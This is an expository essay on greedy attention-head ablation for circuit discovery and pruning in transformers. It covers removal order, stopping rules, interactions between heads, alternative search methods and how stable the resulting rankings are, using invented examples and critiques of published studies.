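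The order of the trials matters in this procedure. Suppose a similar sweep over the four invented heads removes any head whose removal lowers the score by less than three points. If it tries them in the order A, B, C, D, it removes A, which lowers the score by one point. It then keeps B, because no remaining head can replace it, removes C, and ends with B and D and a score of 90. In the order D, C, B, A, it keeps D, removes C, and then removes B, which lowers the score by two points. It must then keep A, so it ends with A and D and a score of 89. The greedy loop compares A and B in the same round and removes the one whose removal lowers the score less, so the order matters only when scores tie. Conmy and colleagues treat the order as a setting to choose, and report one case where it affected their results. By default, they go from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads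 to lower-numbered ones.

ACDC also treats improvements differently. It uses KL divergence, which counts every departure from the intact model's predictions, including corrections of its mistakes. Removing head C raises the invented model's score from 90 to 91, so the greedy loop removes it at once. ACDC could keep a component like C if removing it changed the predictions enough. This is reasonable for explaining what the model does, including its errors, but someone pruning the model would prefer the higher score.

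The threshold applies to each removal separately and sets no limit on the total. A thousand removals that each add slightly less than τ can together add almost 1,000τ.

### When to stop

Algorithm 1 stops after removing B heads, regardless of the score. It resets the best score so far to minus infinity at the start of each round, so the first candidate always beats it and every round removes a head. On ImageNet, removing 48 heads from ViT-B/16 with the combined score lowered test accuracy from 80.67% to 73.61%, and fine-tuning raised it to 80.22%. A fixed budget made sense here because Gabetni and colleagues wanted to compare their model with other pruned models of the same size, and they could recover much of the lost accuracy by fine-tuning.

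A floor on S is more useful to a researcher looking for the fewest heads that can still perform a task. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) uses the equivalent rule for a loss. The paper studies transformers that learn to continue patterns, and describes the weights as a combination of directions, each of which corresponds to a simple action such as looking one position back. The search repeatedly drops the direction whose removal raises the loss least, and stops when any further removal would push the loss above a set limit. It uses the same batch of data throughout, because otherwise the losses for two candidates might differ only because the batches did.

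With a floor of 85, the search in the invented example would stop after two removals, because the best option in round 3 scores 79. B and D would remain, with a score of 90, the same as the intact model's. Removal by a one-shot ranking would also stop after two heads if the researcher checked the score each time, since the third removal would lower it to 45. A floor can thus limit the damage from a poor ranking, but it leaves a larger circuit.

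When the loop stops at a floor, even the best remaining candidate has failed, so no single head can go. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call such a circuit locally minimal. A budget gives no such assurance, since it can run out while harmless heads remain. But even in a locally minimal circuit, it may be possible to remove two or more components together. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and returns $x_2$. It has six components:

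- $v_1$ outputs $x_2$.
- $v_2$ and $v_3$ both output $x_1$.
- $v_4$ and $v_5$ both output 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match.
- $v_6$ always outputs 0.

The network returns 1 if an odd number of components output 1, and 0 otherwise. Each matching pair cancels, so $v_1$ alone would be enough.

Suppose S is accuracy over the four possible inputs and the floor is 100%. The greedy loop removes $v_6$ and then stops, because removing any other component lowers accuracy to 50%. It keeps five components, although one would be enough. With a budget of four removals and no floor, the loop continues after removing $v_6$. If ties go to the lowest-numbered component, it next removes $v_1$ and $v_2$, and accuracy is 50% after each removal. Removing $v_4$ then brings accuracy back to 100%, with only $v_3$ and $v_5$ left. A fifth removal would lower it to 50% again.

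Real heads are unlikely to cancel out this exactly, but the example shows that the score can recover after a fall, so a smaller workable circuit may exist beyond the point where the score first drops below a floor. Hadad and colleagues prove that this problem disappears when the test for a good circuit is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. A single sweep that drops every component it can then leaves a circuit that would fail after removing any group of components, though a different passing circuit may be smaller. Scores such as accuracy do not guarantee monotonicity, because switching a head back on sometimes lowers them.

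A researcher can let the loop run without a preset stopping point, record S after every removal and choose a cut-off from the curve. Eyceoz and colleagues did something similar with attention blocks. The loss rose slowly and almost linearly for the first seven removals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the first four in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then more steeply. They used these bends to decide how many blocks to remove in their main tests.

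The recorded curve tends to look slightly too good because the loop picks and scores each winner on the same data. A search with a floor can therefore run too long. Rescoring each round's winner on examples the search has not used gives a less biased score to compare with the floor.

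## When the effect of one head depends on the others

The greedy loop measures the remaining heads again in every round because removing one head can change the cost of removing another. Write D(X) for the fall in the score when the heads in X are off. The interaction between heads i and j is the part of their joint cost that their separate costs don't predict:

$$I(i,j) = D(\{i,j\}) - D(\{i\}) - D(\{j\})$$

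If removing several heads always changed the score by the sum of their individual effects, a one-shot ablation ranking would find the best set for any budget, and the extra rounds would be unnecessary. The table shows four ways two heads can relate, using hypothetical models that all score 90 when intact.

| Relation | Without i | Without j | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80 | 80 | 70 | 0 |
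| Redundancy | 89 | 89 | 50 | +38 |
| Chain | 70 | 70 | 70 | −20 |
| Cancellation | 70 | 70 | 90 | −40 |

Redundant heads do the same job, like A and B in the worked example. In a chain, one head uses what the other writes, as in the pair that continues repeated sequences. Removing either head breaks the chain, and removing the second does no further harm. Cancelling heads write opposing vectors, so removing just one does harm by leaving the other unopposed, but removing both is harmless.

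### Redundancy in a trained model

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Yongzhong Xu measured redundancy in a small model with 128 heads, trained on children's stories and on recalling a codeword. Xu switched off the four first-layer heads that attend to the codeword, first one at a time and then together.

| First-layer heads off | Accuracy | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | – |
| Head 3 | 83.1% | 1.2 |
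| Head 6 | 80.7% | 3.6 |
| Head 14 | 77.2% | 7.1 |
| Head 15 | 59.6% | 24.7 |
| All four | 15.1% | 69.2 |
| Four others, as a control | 84.7% | −0.4 |

The four separate drops add up to 36.6 points, little more than half of the joint drop. Head 3 looks almost dispensable when switched off alone. Switching off a random set of first-layer heads also gave 83.1%.

All four heads are in the same layer, so none of them reads another's output, and switching one off doesn't change the outputs of the other three. The redundancy therefore arises where later layers and the score use the sum of those outputs. The accuracy metric may account for part of it. If each head adds evidence for the right codeword, the model can lose some of that evidence and still rank the codeword first, making errors only when too little is left.

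A one-shot ranking doesn't measure the missing 32.6 points. A loop that removed these four heads one at a time would measure them, because the drops from successive removals must add up to 69.2 points in any order. At some point, a head that had shown little effect earlier would show a large one, and the loop could remove a different head instead.

### Backup heads

Later heads can also change their output when an earlier head is removed, an active form of redundancy that researchers call self-repair. The best-known case is in GPT-2 small on indirect-object identification, the task from Li and Janson's tests in which Ann gives the apple to Tom. Heads called name movers copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When an experimenter ablates them, backup name movers partly replace them, and other heads that normally lower the right name's score lower it less.

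*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether ablation can find eight known backup heads among the 141 heads left after excluding the three main name movers. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model placed a backup head above a non-backup head only 60% of the time (chance is 50%). Ranking them by how much that effect grew once the three name movers were removed raised this to 94%.

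The greedy loop would probably discard many of these backups early, since they do little while the name movers are working. This is the right choice for pruning, because the model keeps the name movers and loses only spare capacity. But a reader who treated the surviving heads as a full account of the task would miss the backups. A search that removes the most damaging head first has a better chance of finding them, because it removes the name movers and then measures the remaining heads again.

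### A cancelling pair

Measuring again does not help with cancellation. For example, a hypothetical model has four heads, P, Q, R and T, and scores 90 when intact. In this table, the diagonal gives the score with one head off, and every other cell gives the score with two heads off.

| | P | Q | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 70 | 90 | 68 | 67 |
| **Q** | 90 | 70 | 68 | 67 |
| **R** | 68 | 68 | 88 | 84 |
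| **T** | 67 | 67 | 84 | 87 |

With a budget of two, the loop removes R in round 1, which leaves a score of 88. In round 2 it removes T, which leaves 84, because removing P or Q instead would leave 68. Removing only P and Q would have left the score at 90. A one-shot ranking also misses this pair.

The loop misses the better pair, P and Q, because removing either one in round 1 lowers the score by 20 points, and the loop always removes the head whose removal lowers the score least. The same thing happens in every later round, so the loop keeps both heads even though removing them together would not lower the score. A chain of heads causes a milder form of the same problem. If ten heads form a chain that contributes 20 points in total, removing any one of them lowers the score by 20, so the loop may instead remove ten unrelated heads that each lower it by 3.

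Cancellation can arise from zero ablation itself. Suppose P adds a large constant vector to the residual stream and Q adds its opposite. Zeroing one leaves the other's constant unbalanced, while zeroing both changes nothing. Mean ablation would preserve both constants, so ablating either head would look harmless from the start.

Heads also oppose each other in the information they carry. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that this opposition is already present in the intact model, whereas most earlier work looked for compensation after a deletion. The paper gives a law relating one head's effect to the strength of another's signal, and in the indirect-object task, all seven heads that followed it were counterweights. Opposition is weaker than cancellation, however. The name movers must outweigh the heads that push against them for the model to answer correctly, so removing both groups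 would still do harm. P and Q are an extreme case, and it is unclear how often real heads come close to it.

### HeadMap's masking experiments

The most detailed published comparison of one-shot and repeated measurement for single heads is by Wang and colleagues. They masked heads in LLaMA2-7B on eight datasets of common-sense questions and sentence completions. From each dataset they took the 64 correctly answered examples with the lowest loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the words in the right answer. Because easy examples might behave unusually, they also plotted the loss over all the examples as they masked the heads they had found, and this curve closely matched the one for the selected examples.

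Wang and colleagues first masked each head alone. The largest rise in loss was 3.02 on SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, and 2.58 on HellaSwag, which asks for a plausible continuation of a passage. A rise of 3.02 divides the typical probability of a correct word by about 20, yet they treat these rises as minor and conclude that no single head drives the model's answers. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the heat map for SIQA, whose scale runs from about 2.5 to 4.25. If the worst head raised the loss by 3.02 to reach the top of that scale, the intact loss was about 1.2, and masking even the least important head would have roughly doubled it.

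Next, they masked the heads from their one-shot baseline layer by layer, eight per layer, up to 256 heads. The loss rose over the first few layers, but masking more heads after the fifth layer made little difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that some later heads merely reinforce what earlier heads have written, so they lose their influence once the earlier heads are masked.

In that explanation, the heads form a chain in which the later ones depend on input from the earlier ones. If the later heads had been duplicates, masking the earlier heads would have made the later ones more important. One would expect a flat curve if the later heads had lost their input. Their scores in the one-shot ranking came from the intact model, where they still had it.

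Their third method, layer-conditioned search, measures each layer with the earlier choices already off:

```
chosen = empty set

for each layer, from first to last:
    for each head in the layer:
        loss[head] = loss with chosen and this head off
    add the n heads with the highest loss to chosen
```

With n = 8, this again selects 256 heads. Masking them raised the loss more than masking either the one-shot selection or eight random heads per layer, so measuring again produced a more damaging set.

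The method can still miss interactions between heads in the same layer, because it scores all 32 against the same background and picks eight at once, without measuring again after each choice. In Xu's model, all four codeword heads were in one layer, so a layer-conditioned search would have scored them separately, just as a one-shot ranking does. The method also never measures an early head with later heads turned off.

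### Was the model still working?

A greedy search for the most damaging heads breaks the model further with each ablation, which may make later measurements meaningless. LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4. At a higher loss, the model gives the correct token less probability than uniform guessing would.

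On four of the eight datasets, the scales on Wang and colleagues' heat maps of the layer-conditioned search extend well past the loss expected from guessing. They reach about 25 on the science-question sets ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, 20 on the yes-or-no set BoolQ, and 16 on ARC-Easy. On the other four, including SIQA and HellaSwag, they reach 10 or 11, which is about the level of guessing. Unless a single head added many points to the loss by itself, the search was choosing between heads in a model that had already stopped working. This most likely affected the later layers, since the number of masked heads only grows.

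In such a model, the loss is highest when removing a head makes the model more confident in a wrong answer. The working model does not necessarily use that head for the task. The search could avoid this problem by stopping once the loss reaches 10.4 or by masking fewer heads per layer.

Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning results offer some support for the selection as a whole. They trained small add-on modules that strengthen the chosen heads, and accuracy over the eight datasets averaged 76.78%, compared with 75.15% when they strengthened random heads. On LLaMA3-8B the figures were 85.74% and 84.74%. But these gains could come mostly from the early layers, and they didn't compare the chosen heads with heads from the one-shot selection, so the experiment doesn't show that conditioning on earlier layers improved the result.

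Gabetni and colleagues' loop is less exposed to this problem. It removes the least damaging head at each step, which keeps the model working as long as possible, so most of its measurements come from a model that still performs the task.

### What exhaustive search finds

A greedy search returns one set of heads and no information about the sets it passed over. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched much more widely, and in some cases tried every possibility. They used Pythia-160m, a 144-head language model that its developers trained ten times from different random seeds.

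Their test swapped activations instead of removing heads. In the sentence about Ann and Tom, Ann gives the apple and the answer is "Tom". They also ran a second version in which Tom gives the apple and the answer is "Ann". Then they reran the first version, but replaced the outputs of a small set of heads with the outputs those heads had produced at the end of the second. The swap succeeded if the model now rated "Ann" as more likely than "Tom". They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the swap succeeded on more than 90% of 1,000 sentence pairs.

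All ten models could do the task, but the smallest sufficient set varied from one head to five.

| Smallest sufficient set found | Training runs | Task accuracy | Success rate of the best single head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 2 | 97.9–99.1% | 97.8–99.4% |
| 2 heads | 4 | 96.0–98.9% | 61.4–88.9% |
| 3 heads | 3 | 90.6–98.6% | 23.6–75.4% |
| 5 heads | 1 | 97.0% | 28.9% |

He and colleagues tested each head individually in all ten runs. In the four runs that needed three or more heads, they also tested all 10,296 pairs and found none that was sufficient, so the sets of one, two and three heads are the smallest possible. The set of five came from a partial search, so a sufficient set of three or four heads might exist.

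The smallest set found also changed size during training. In the run where it ended with five heads, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards. Over the same period, the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the set grew from one head to five, changing size many times along the way.

These sets differ from what a removal search would leave, because every other head still runs during a swap. A set of one means that a single head can carry the choice of name to the output, not that the other 143 could be removed. Still, the results are evidence against reusing one model's head budget for another, even when the two have the same architecture, training recipe and accuracy.

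Testing heads one at a time gives a search little information, as He and colleagues' results for GPT-2 small show. They took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets. The best single head succeeded on 7.2% of sentence pairs, the best pair on 46.6% and the best three on 90.5%. If success rates added up, three heads could not have passed 22%. A search that builds a circuit one head at a time would have to choose its first head using success rates of 7.2% or less. Part of the jump from one head to three comes from the all-or-nothing test, which counts a swap as a failure even if it moves the model most of the way towards the other name. He and colleagues therefore picked the 14 heads by how far each one shifted the balance between the two names, which captures partial progress.

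In five other models with the same architecture, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads was sufficient. A greedy search that removed either head of such a pair early could never restore it. The search may well avoid this mistake, but we can't tell from its output. If a single search path ends with five heads, we know that five are enough, but not whether two would have been.

Searching more widely is also risky, because the best of many candidates scores well partly by luck. In the Pythia models, He and colleagues collected 855 cases in which no set proposed by their search was sufficient with one head fewer. Yet 151 of these cases appeared to pass on the 256 sentence pairs used for the search.

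### Keeping more than one path open

The simplest extension lets the search reverse a decision by turning a removed head back on and removing another in its place. In the example with P, Q, R and T, single swaps don't help, because the result with R and T off scores 84 and every swap lowers the score to 67 or 68. To improve on this, the search would have to swap two heads at once.

Beam search keeps several sets after each round instead of one, and extends them all. With a width of two, it would keep R and T after round 1 and still miss the better pair. With a width of three, it would also keep P or Q, and in round 2 it would find that removing the other brings the score back to 90. He and colleagues used beam search with a width of four for their larger sets in the Pythia models, adding heads instead of removing them. The width needed depends on how many harmless-looking heads rank above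 the cancelling pair, and in a model with 144 heads there could be dozens.

### A\* pruning

A\* is a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path through a graph. It ranks each partial path by its length so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining, and it can return to a path it had set aside. If the estimate is never too high, A\* always finds the shortest path.

Parnami, Singh and Joshi (2021), in *Pruning Attention Heads of Transformer Models Using A\* Search*, applied the idea to BERT. They start from a procedure they call local pruning, which is the greedy loop with accuracy as the score, four years before Gabetni and colleagues published theirs. Their aim was to reduce the number of evaluations, so they set a limit on the total fall in accuracy and stop testing heads that seem unlikely to fit within it. Each round has four steps:

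1. Measure the fall in accuracy from removing each head still in the search.
2. Remove the head with the smallest fall and deduct its cost from the limit.
3. Assume that every other head will cost as much in the next round as it did in this one.
4. Going from the cheapest head upwards, add up the estimated extra costs, and permanently exclude every head from the point where the total passes what is left of the limit.

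Despite its name, the method follows a single path without backtracking, so it lacks A\*'s guarantee. The excluded heads stay in the model.

The estimate in step 3 is safe only if removing other heads never reduces the damage from removing a given head. This holds when heads are redundant but not when they cancel each other out. In the four-head example with a limit of 10 points, the method first removes R, which uses 2 points and leaves 8. Removing T would add an estimated 1 point, so T stays in the search. Removing P would add 18, so the method excludes P and Q after the first round and never tries them again.

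Parnami and colleagues' results show that the condition fails in practice. On film and product reviews, accuracy rose during the early removals, peaked and then fell. While accuracy is rising, the drop in accuracy recorded for each removed head is smaller than the smallest drop in the round before, so the drop for that head must have shrunk since then. Some of this may be noise, because they used their test data to choose the heads. Either way, the failure did little harm, because the search excluded no heads until the drops became positive.

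The method removed about 40% of BERT's heads with no loss of accuracy. On Amazon reviews, with the loss limited to 3 points, it removed 96 of the 144 heads, and accuracy fell from 92.46% to 89.74%. Random removal within the same limit typically stopped at about 30 heads.

The searches took between 5,282 and 7,496 evaluations, which Parnami and colleagues compare with 10,440 for ranking all 144 heads. A fairer comparison is with a greedy loop that stops at the same number of heads. Removing 96 heads takes the greedy loop 9,264 evaluations, while A\* pruning took 7,496, or 19% fewer. With the smallest limit on the same dataset, where 76 heads were removed, A\* pruning took 35% fewer evaluations than the greedy loop.

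### Testing heads in groups

Chowdhary and colleagues avoid ranking single heads altogether. Their search for K-MSHC circuits, which they ran on the language model Gemma-9B, begins with whole layers. It ablates every window of five adjacent layers and gives each layer the smallest fall in score among the windows that contain it. The layers with the highest values supply the candidate heads. (The published pseudocode starts these values at zero and only ever lowers them, so a harmful ablation could never register. They need to start at a large number.)

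The second stage switches off all the candidate heads and adds random groups back. It draws ten groups, each half the size of the candidate set, and finds the one that restores the least performance. If that group fails to reach the threshold, the search discards all of its heads. Otherwise it halves the group size and continues until the groups contain K = 10 heads.

Chowdhary and colleagues scored the model by how well a linear classifier could separate right from wrong examples using the model's final-layer vectors. For checking arithmetic, this score was 0.99 in the intact model and 0.55 without the critical layers. The threshold was lenient, since a group only had to restore a quarter of the difference, which means reaching 0.66.

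Evaluating heads in groups lets the search detect joint effects that single removals miss. It could remove two heads whose effects cancel, for example, if both were in a discarded group. But it can also remove useful heads. A group may score badly because it lacks one head that the others depend on, and the search then discards the whole group.

The selected heads varied across 20 trials. Chowdhary and colleagues suggest that each task may have several circuits that work equally well. The random groups and small batches of 50 examples would also produce some variation, so the trials don't separate the two causes.

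### Learning all the switches together

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) replace the on-off switches with gates that can take any value from 0 to 1. They freeze the model's weights and adjust all the gates at once by gradient descent to make the model predict the right text as well as possible. A head that makes no difference could end up with any gate value, so they fit the gates twice from a shared starting point, once with a gentle push towards 1 and once with a gentle push towards 0.

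Comparing the two fits shows whether each head helps with the task, interferes with it, or is irrelevant. A head helps if its gate stays high despite the push towards 0, and interferes if its gate stays low despite the push towards 1. A head is irrelevant if its gate follows the push in both fits.

Moving all the gates together offers a way out of the trap with P and Q. Suppose the score depends on their gates as

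$$S = 90 - 20\,(g_P - g_Q)^2$$

This gives 90 with both heads on, 70 with either one off and 90 with both off, as in the example. The greedy loop has to turn off one head first, which lowers the score by 20 points. Gradient descent can lower both gates at the same rate, which keeps the score at 90, so a gentle push towards 0 is enough to remove the pair.

If two heads do the same job, pushing the gates towards 0 can switch off either one, and small differences between fits determine which, so the result is arbitrary. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times for each of four Llama 3 models on tasks involving syntax, common sense and mathematics. Overall, 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one fit, but few did so in all ten. On the syntax task, no model had more than 1.5% of its heads helping in all ten fits, while on mathematics the share was between 18% and 38%.

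Nam and colleagues conclude that these models contain several sufficient sub-circuits with little overlap, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Some of the variation could also arise because fits converge to different solutions for purely numerical reasons. But when the researchers ablated heads according to their scores, the model's predictions changed as the labels implied, so the labels are more than noise. A single greedy run on such a model would find one of the sub-circuits without revealing that the others exist.

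Gating has two limits as a replacement for the loop. Like other gradient methods, it can't directly optimise accuracy or AUROC. A gate can also settle at an intermediate value such as 0.4, which a pruner has to round to 0 or 1, and the rounded model may perform differently from the fitted one.

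## How to read the ranking

A head's place in the order of removal records the result of one comparison. In round t, removing head $h_t$ left a higher score than removing any other head that was still on. The cost of that removal is

$$c_t = S(M_{\setminus R_{t-1}}) - S(M_{\setminus R_t})$$

How much ablating a head affects performance depends on which heads are already off, how performance is scored, and the data used. If any of these changes, the head's rank can change too.

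The score drops in one run add up to the total drop, but each head's share depends on the order of removal. In the invented model with duplicate heads A and B, the score is 91 after C is removed. Removing A then lowers it by 1 point, and removing B next lowers it by 45. In the opposite order, removing B lowers it by 2 points and removing A by 44. The total is 46 points either way, but the one-point difference between A and B in round 2 puts A near the bottom of the ranking and B at the top.

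Near-duplicate heads also swap places in real models. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) selects the eight heads whose attention best separates relevant documents from irrelevant ones. Resampling the calibration data typically changed one head at the edge of the list, and the new head's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with those of the head it replaced. This method doesn't remove any heads. A swap could matter more in a greedy search, because each removal changes the model that is measured in later rounds.

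Ranks also don't show how much each removal affected performance. The effects of the 40th and 41st removals might differ by a hundredth of a point or by five points, so a published ranking is easier to interpret if it includes each $c_t$. If the search stops after B removals, it leaves the surviving heads unranked. Gabetni and colleagues plot the outputs of the "six most important" heads for OOD detection on CIFAR-100, which they identify as the last six the search pruned. These are the most important heads only if the search ran until none were left. In a search that stopped after removing 24 of the 144 heads, the number they pruned for CIFAR-100, the last six removed would rank below all 120 survivors.

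### Circuits for accuracy and for OOD detection

If the ranking carries information about the task, searches that use different scores should produce circuits with different strengths. Gabetni and colleagues' ImageNet results allow this comparison. Each circuit below keeps 96 of ViT-B/16's 144 heads, without retraining.

| Model | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80.67% | 84.40% |
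| Circuit selected for accuracy | 73.41% | 80.80% |
| Circuit selected for OOD detection | 71.11% | 81.89% |
| Circuit selected for the combined score | 73.61% | 81.86% |

The accuracy circuit scores 2.30 points higher than the OOD circuit on accuracy but 1.09 points lower on AUROC. The OOD circuit also does better on another measure of OOD detection. With the confidence threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, it wrongly accepts 55.24% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 57.69% for the accuracy circuit.

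The accuracy gap is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test images, since an accuracy near 73% on about 49,500 images has a standard error of about 0.2 points. The search is a bigger source of doubt, because Gabetni and colleagues report only one circuit per score. Two accuracy searches on different samples of images might also produce circuits a point or two apart, and without knowing how much they vary, it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the choice of score. The two circuits are also similar in that both lose at least seven points of accuracy compared with the intact model, about three times the difference between them.

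The combined circuit has the highest accuracy of the three and comes within 0.03 points of the best AUROC, even though it should be a compromise between the two metrics. Its accuracy is only 0.20 points higher than the accuracy circuit's, a difference of about 100 test images, which could be due to chance. If exactly one of the two circuits is right on a tenth of the images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.14 points.

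Noise in the scoring data or a poor sequence of greedy choices could also explain this result. Gabetni and colleagues don't specify which ordinary images the search used, but if there were only a few hundred, many heads would have tied on accuracy. The combined search could break those ties by AUROC, which may have preserved accuracy better than breaking them by the order in which the loop tested the heads.

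Rescoring both circuits on the images used in the accuracy search would help distinguish these explanations. If the combined circuit also scores higher on those images, the accuracy search missed a better set of the same size. If the accuracy circuit scores higher there but lower on the test set, its advantage was specific to the search images. Gabetni and colleagues don't report these scores.

### Distances inside the OOD circuit

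Gabetni and colleagues also examined the head outputs in the OOD circuit for CIFAR-100. In the last attention layer, they took each head's output at the class token, an extra position whose final vector the model uses to classify the image. They averaged each head's outputs separately over ordinary images and OOD images, measured the distance between these two centroids, and averaged that distance over heads.

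The average distance was 29% larger in the OOD circuit (2.26) than in the full model (1.75). It was larger on all five test datasets, by between 21% and 33%, and the search had used none of them. Distances were largest for handwritten digits (4.92 in the circuit and 3.69 in the full model) and smallest for CIFAR-10 (1.25 and 0.96), whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-100.

A larger distance makes two groups easier to tell apart only if the groups don't also spread out. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring the gap relative to the spread of the ordinary images. The average Mahalanobis distance rose by only 10%, from 3.03 to 3.32, and the distance for house numbers barely changed, from 3.18 to 3.21. Much of the increase in plain distance therefore seems to come from the outputs varying more overall.

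The average over heads would also rise if the search removed the heads with the smallest distances, even if no surviving head had changed. That would still suggest that the search discards heads of little use for OOD detection, but it would not mean that pruning had improved the model's internal representation, which is how Gabetni and colleagues interpret the increase. They compare the circuit only with the full model. Repeating the measurement on the accuracy circuit, or on a random set of 120 heads, would show whether the increase is specific to the OOD search.

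### Overlap between tasks

If heads have specialised roles, circuits for different tasks should contain different heads. Wang and colleagues compared their LLaMA2-7B circuits for eight common-sense datasets and found overlaps of 0.24 to 0.47. They describe most of these as low and conclude that the circuits vary significantly between tasks.

The formula they print for the overlap can't have produced these numbers. It divides the number of shared heads by the number of heads in the model:

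$$\frac{|H_a \cap H_b|}{L \times H}$$

Each circuit has 256 of the model's 1,024 heads, so dividing the number of shared heads by 1,024 would give two identical circuits a score of 0.25, the highest possible. But the chart shows 1.0 for each circuit compared with itself, and most of its other values are above 0.25. The chart makes sense if the number of shared heads was divided by 256, the size of a circuit.

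Each circuit takes 8 of the 32 heads in every layer, so two circuits chosen at random would have an expected overlap of 0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The lowest observed overlap, 0.24, is in line with random choice, while the highest, 0.47 for ARC-Easy and WinoGrande, is far above it. The average over all 28 pairs is 0.33, and only four pairs fall below 0.30. On LLaMA3-8B, the average is 0.37. The circuits therefore share more heads than unrelated sets would, although most of the heads in one circuit are still not in the other.

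Chance also explains why, as Wang and colleagues note, few heads appear in the circuits of many tasks. They infer that most heads are crucial for only a few tasks, but if all eight circuits were random, only about 28 of the 1,024 heads would appear in five or more of them.

A more useful baseline would be the overlap between two searches on the same task with different examples. If two SIQA circuits shared only 35% of their heads, a 33% overlap between tasks would not indicate specialisation. Wang and colleagues don't report this figure, but they did fine-tune LLaMA2-7B on the other seven datasets while strengthening the heads from the WinoGrande circuit. This kept about three-quarters of the advantage that each dataset's own circuit had over random heads. The WinoGrande circuit shares only about 35% of its heads with the others, so either the shared heads provide most of the benefit or many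 different sets of heads work about equally well.

### How much of the order is noise

A search ranks every head it removes, even when the data can't distinguish that head from its neighbours. This can happen often. In a 2019 translation experiment by Michel and colleagues, only 8 of 96 encoder heads had a significant effect when removed, and at the threshold of 0.01, about one of those eight probably passed by luck. Most of the 96 removals changed the BLEU score by 0.15 points or less, from a starting value of 36.05. If those heads were sorted by BLEU, another set of sentences could easily rearrange most of the order.

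The small effects were partly reproducible, however. For each of their two models, Michel and colleagues repeated the ablations on a second dataset from a different source, and the effects on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.5. The heads with the largest effects on one dataset tended to have the largest on the other, so the extremes of a ranking are more trustworthy than its middle.

Noise in the middle of the ranking does little harm to pruning, because the heads it reorders reduce performance by nearly the same amount when removed at that point in the search. It matters more when a researcher wants to explain why the search kept head 7 and removed head 8, since the difference may come from a handful of test examples.

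Rerunning the search is the most direct way to find out how much of a ranking is stable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) separates two reasons why reruns disagree. Variance comes from using a finite sample of data, while a lack of robustness comes from choices of method, such as what replaces an ablated component. Both effects can be large. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) starts from the finding that a popular gradient-based method returns significantly different circuits on a new sample from the same distribution. It measures this by splitting off four sets of 1,000 examples from about 10,000 and comparing the edges the method selects on each set. The same test would work for greedy ablation, comparing heads instead of edges.

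The number format used for the scores can affect the ranking. *HydraHead* (2026) found a stable ranking of heads from as few as six examples with scores computed in fp16, a 16-bit format. bf16, another 16-bit format, stores fewer digits and could round different scores to the same value.

An unstable ranking can also be a sign that a model has no localised circuit to find. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) looks for heads that make image models respond to written words in a picture. Its method relies on separately trained dictionaries of features, so the paper retrained them and selected heads again. On CLIP ViT-B/16, the rankings had correlations of at least 0.989. On InternVL, the overlap between selections fell from 1.0 in the shallowest selected layer to 0.25 in the deepest, and intervening on the chosen heads had no effect. The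 paper suggests that InternVL had no localised circuit for the method to find, although a greedy search would still have returned a set of heads.

### Scores with room to move

A stable ranking can still mean less than it seems to. Huang used the corrected switch described earlier to work out what evidence a claim about important heads requires.

One requirement is a score that can change when a head is ablated, which is why Huang used log-probability instead of accuracy. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and 0% of a set of simple additions, so if measured by accuracy, ablating any head would have looked harmless on the additions. The log-probability of the correct answer averaged −0.83 on copying and −7.44 on addition, so it could fall further on both tasks.

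A greedy search that scores heads by accuracy can have trouble ranking them both early and late in the same run. BERT starts at 92.55% on SST-2 and ViT-B/16 at 92.15% on CIFAR-100, so many removals in the early rounds may leave accuracy almost unchanged. If the budget allows enough removals to reduce the model to guessing, accuracy can't distinguish between the heads left in the last rounds.

### Matched controls

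Huang also required the chosen heads to have a larger effect than random heads on new data. When ablated, the five heads with the largest effects on the selection half of the copying examples lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412 on the other half, which cuts its typical probability by about a third. For 1,000 random sets of five heads, the average was 0.029. Four of the chosen heads were in the first two layers, where ablation may do more general damage, so Huang also drew 1,000 random sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five, and these averaged 0.051. No random set in either group matched the chosen five. The full ranking of 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves, with a correlation of 0.974.

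These results establish that the five heads matter more for copying than other heads do, but the evidence that they matter for copying in particular was weak. Ablating them also lowered the log-probability on addition, by about two-thirds as much. The difference between the two tasks would be expected to be at least as large for 7.8% of random sets, and this rose to 27.4% in a larger rerun with 500 examples per task. The result was clearer in DistilGPT2, where the figure was 0.1%. Huang places the GPT-2 finding on the third of five rungs, which are, in order: correlation, decodability (whether a component contains the information), an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution, and a mechanistic role.

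Huang's controls needed no extra model runs because they reused effects already measured for single heads. This doesn't work for a greedy circuit, because the search removes heads together. The control has to ablate a random set of the same size together, preferably with the same number of heads from each layer, which takes one evaluation per set. Gabetni and colleagues compare their circuits with other pruning methods but not with random sets, so it isn't clear how much of the 73.61% accuracy would remain after removing 48 heads at random.

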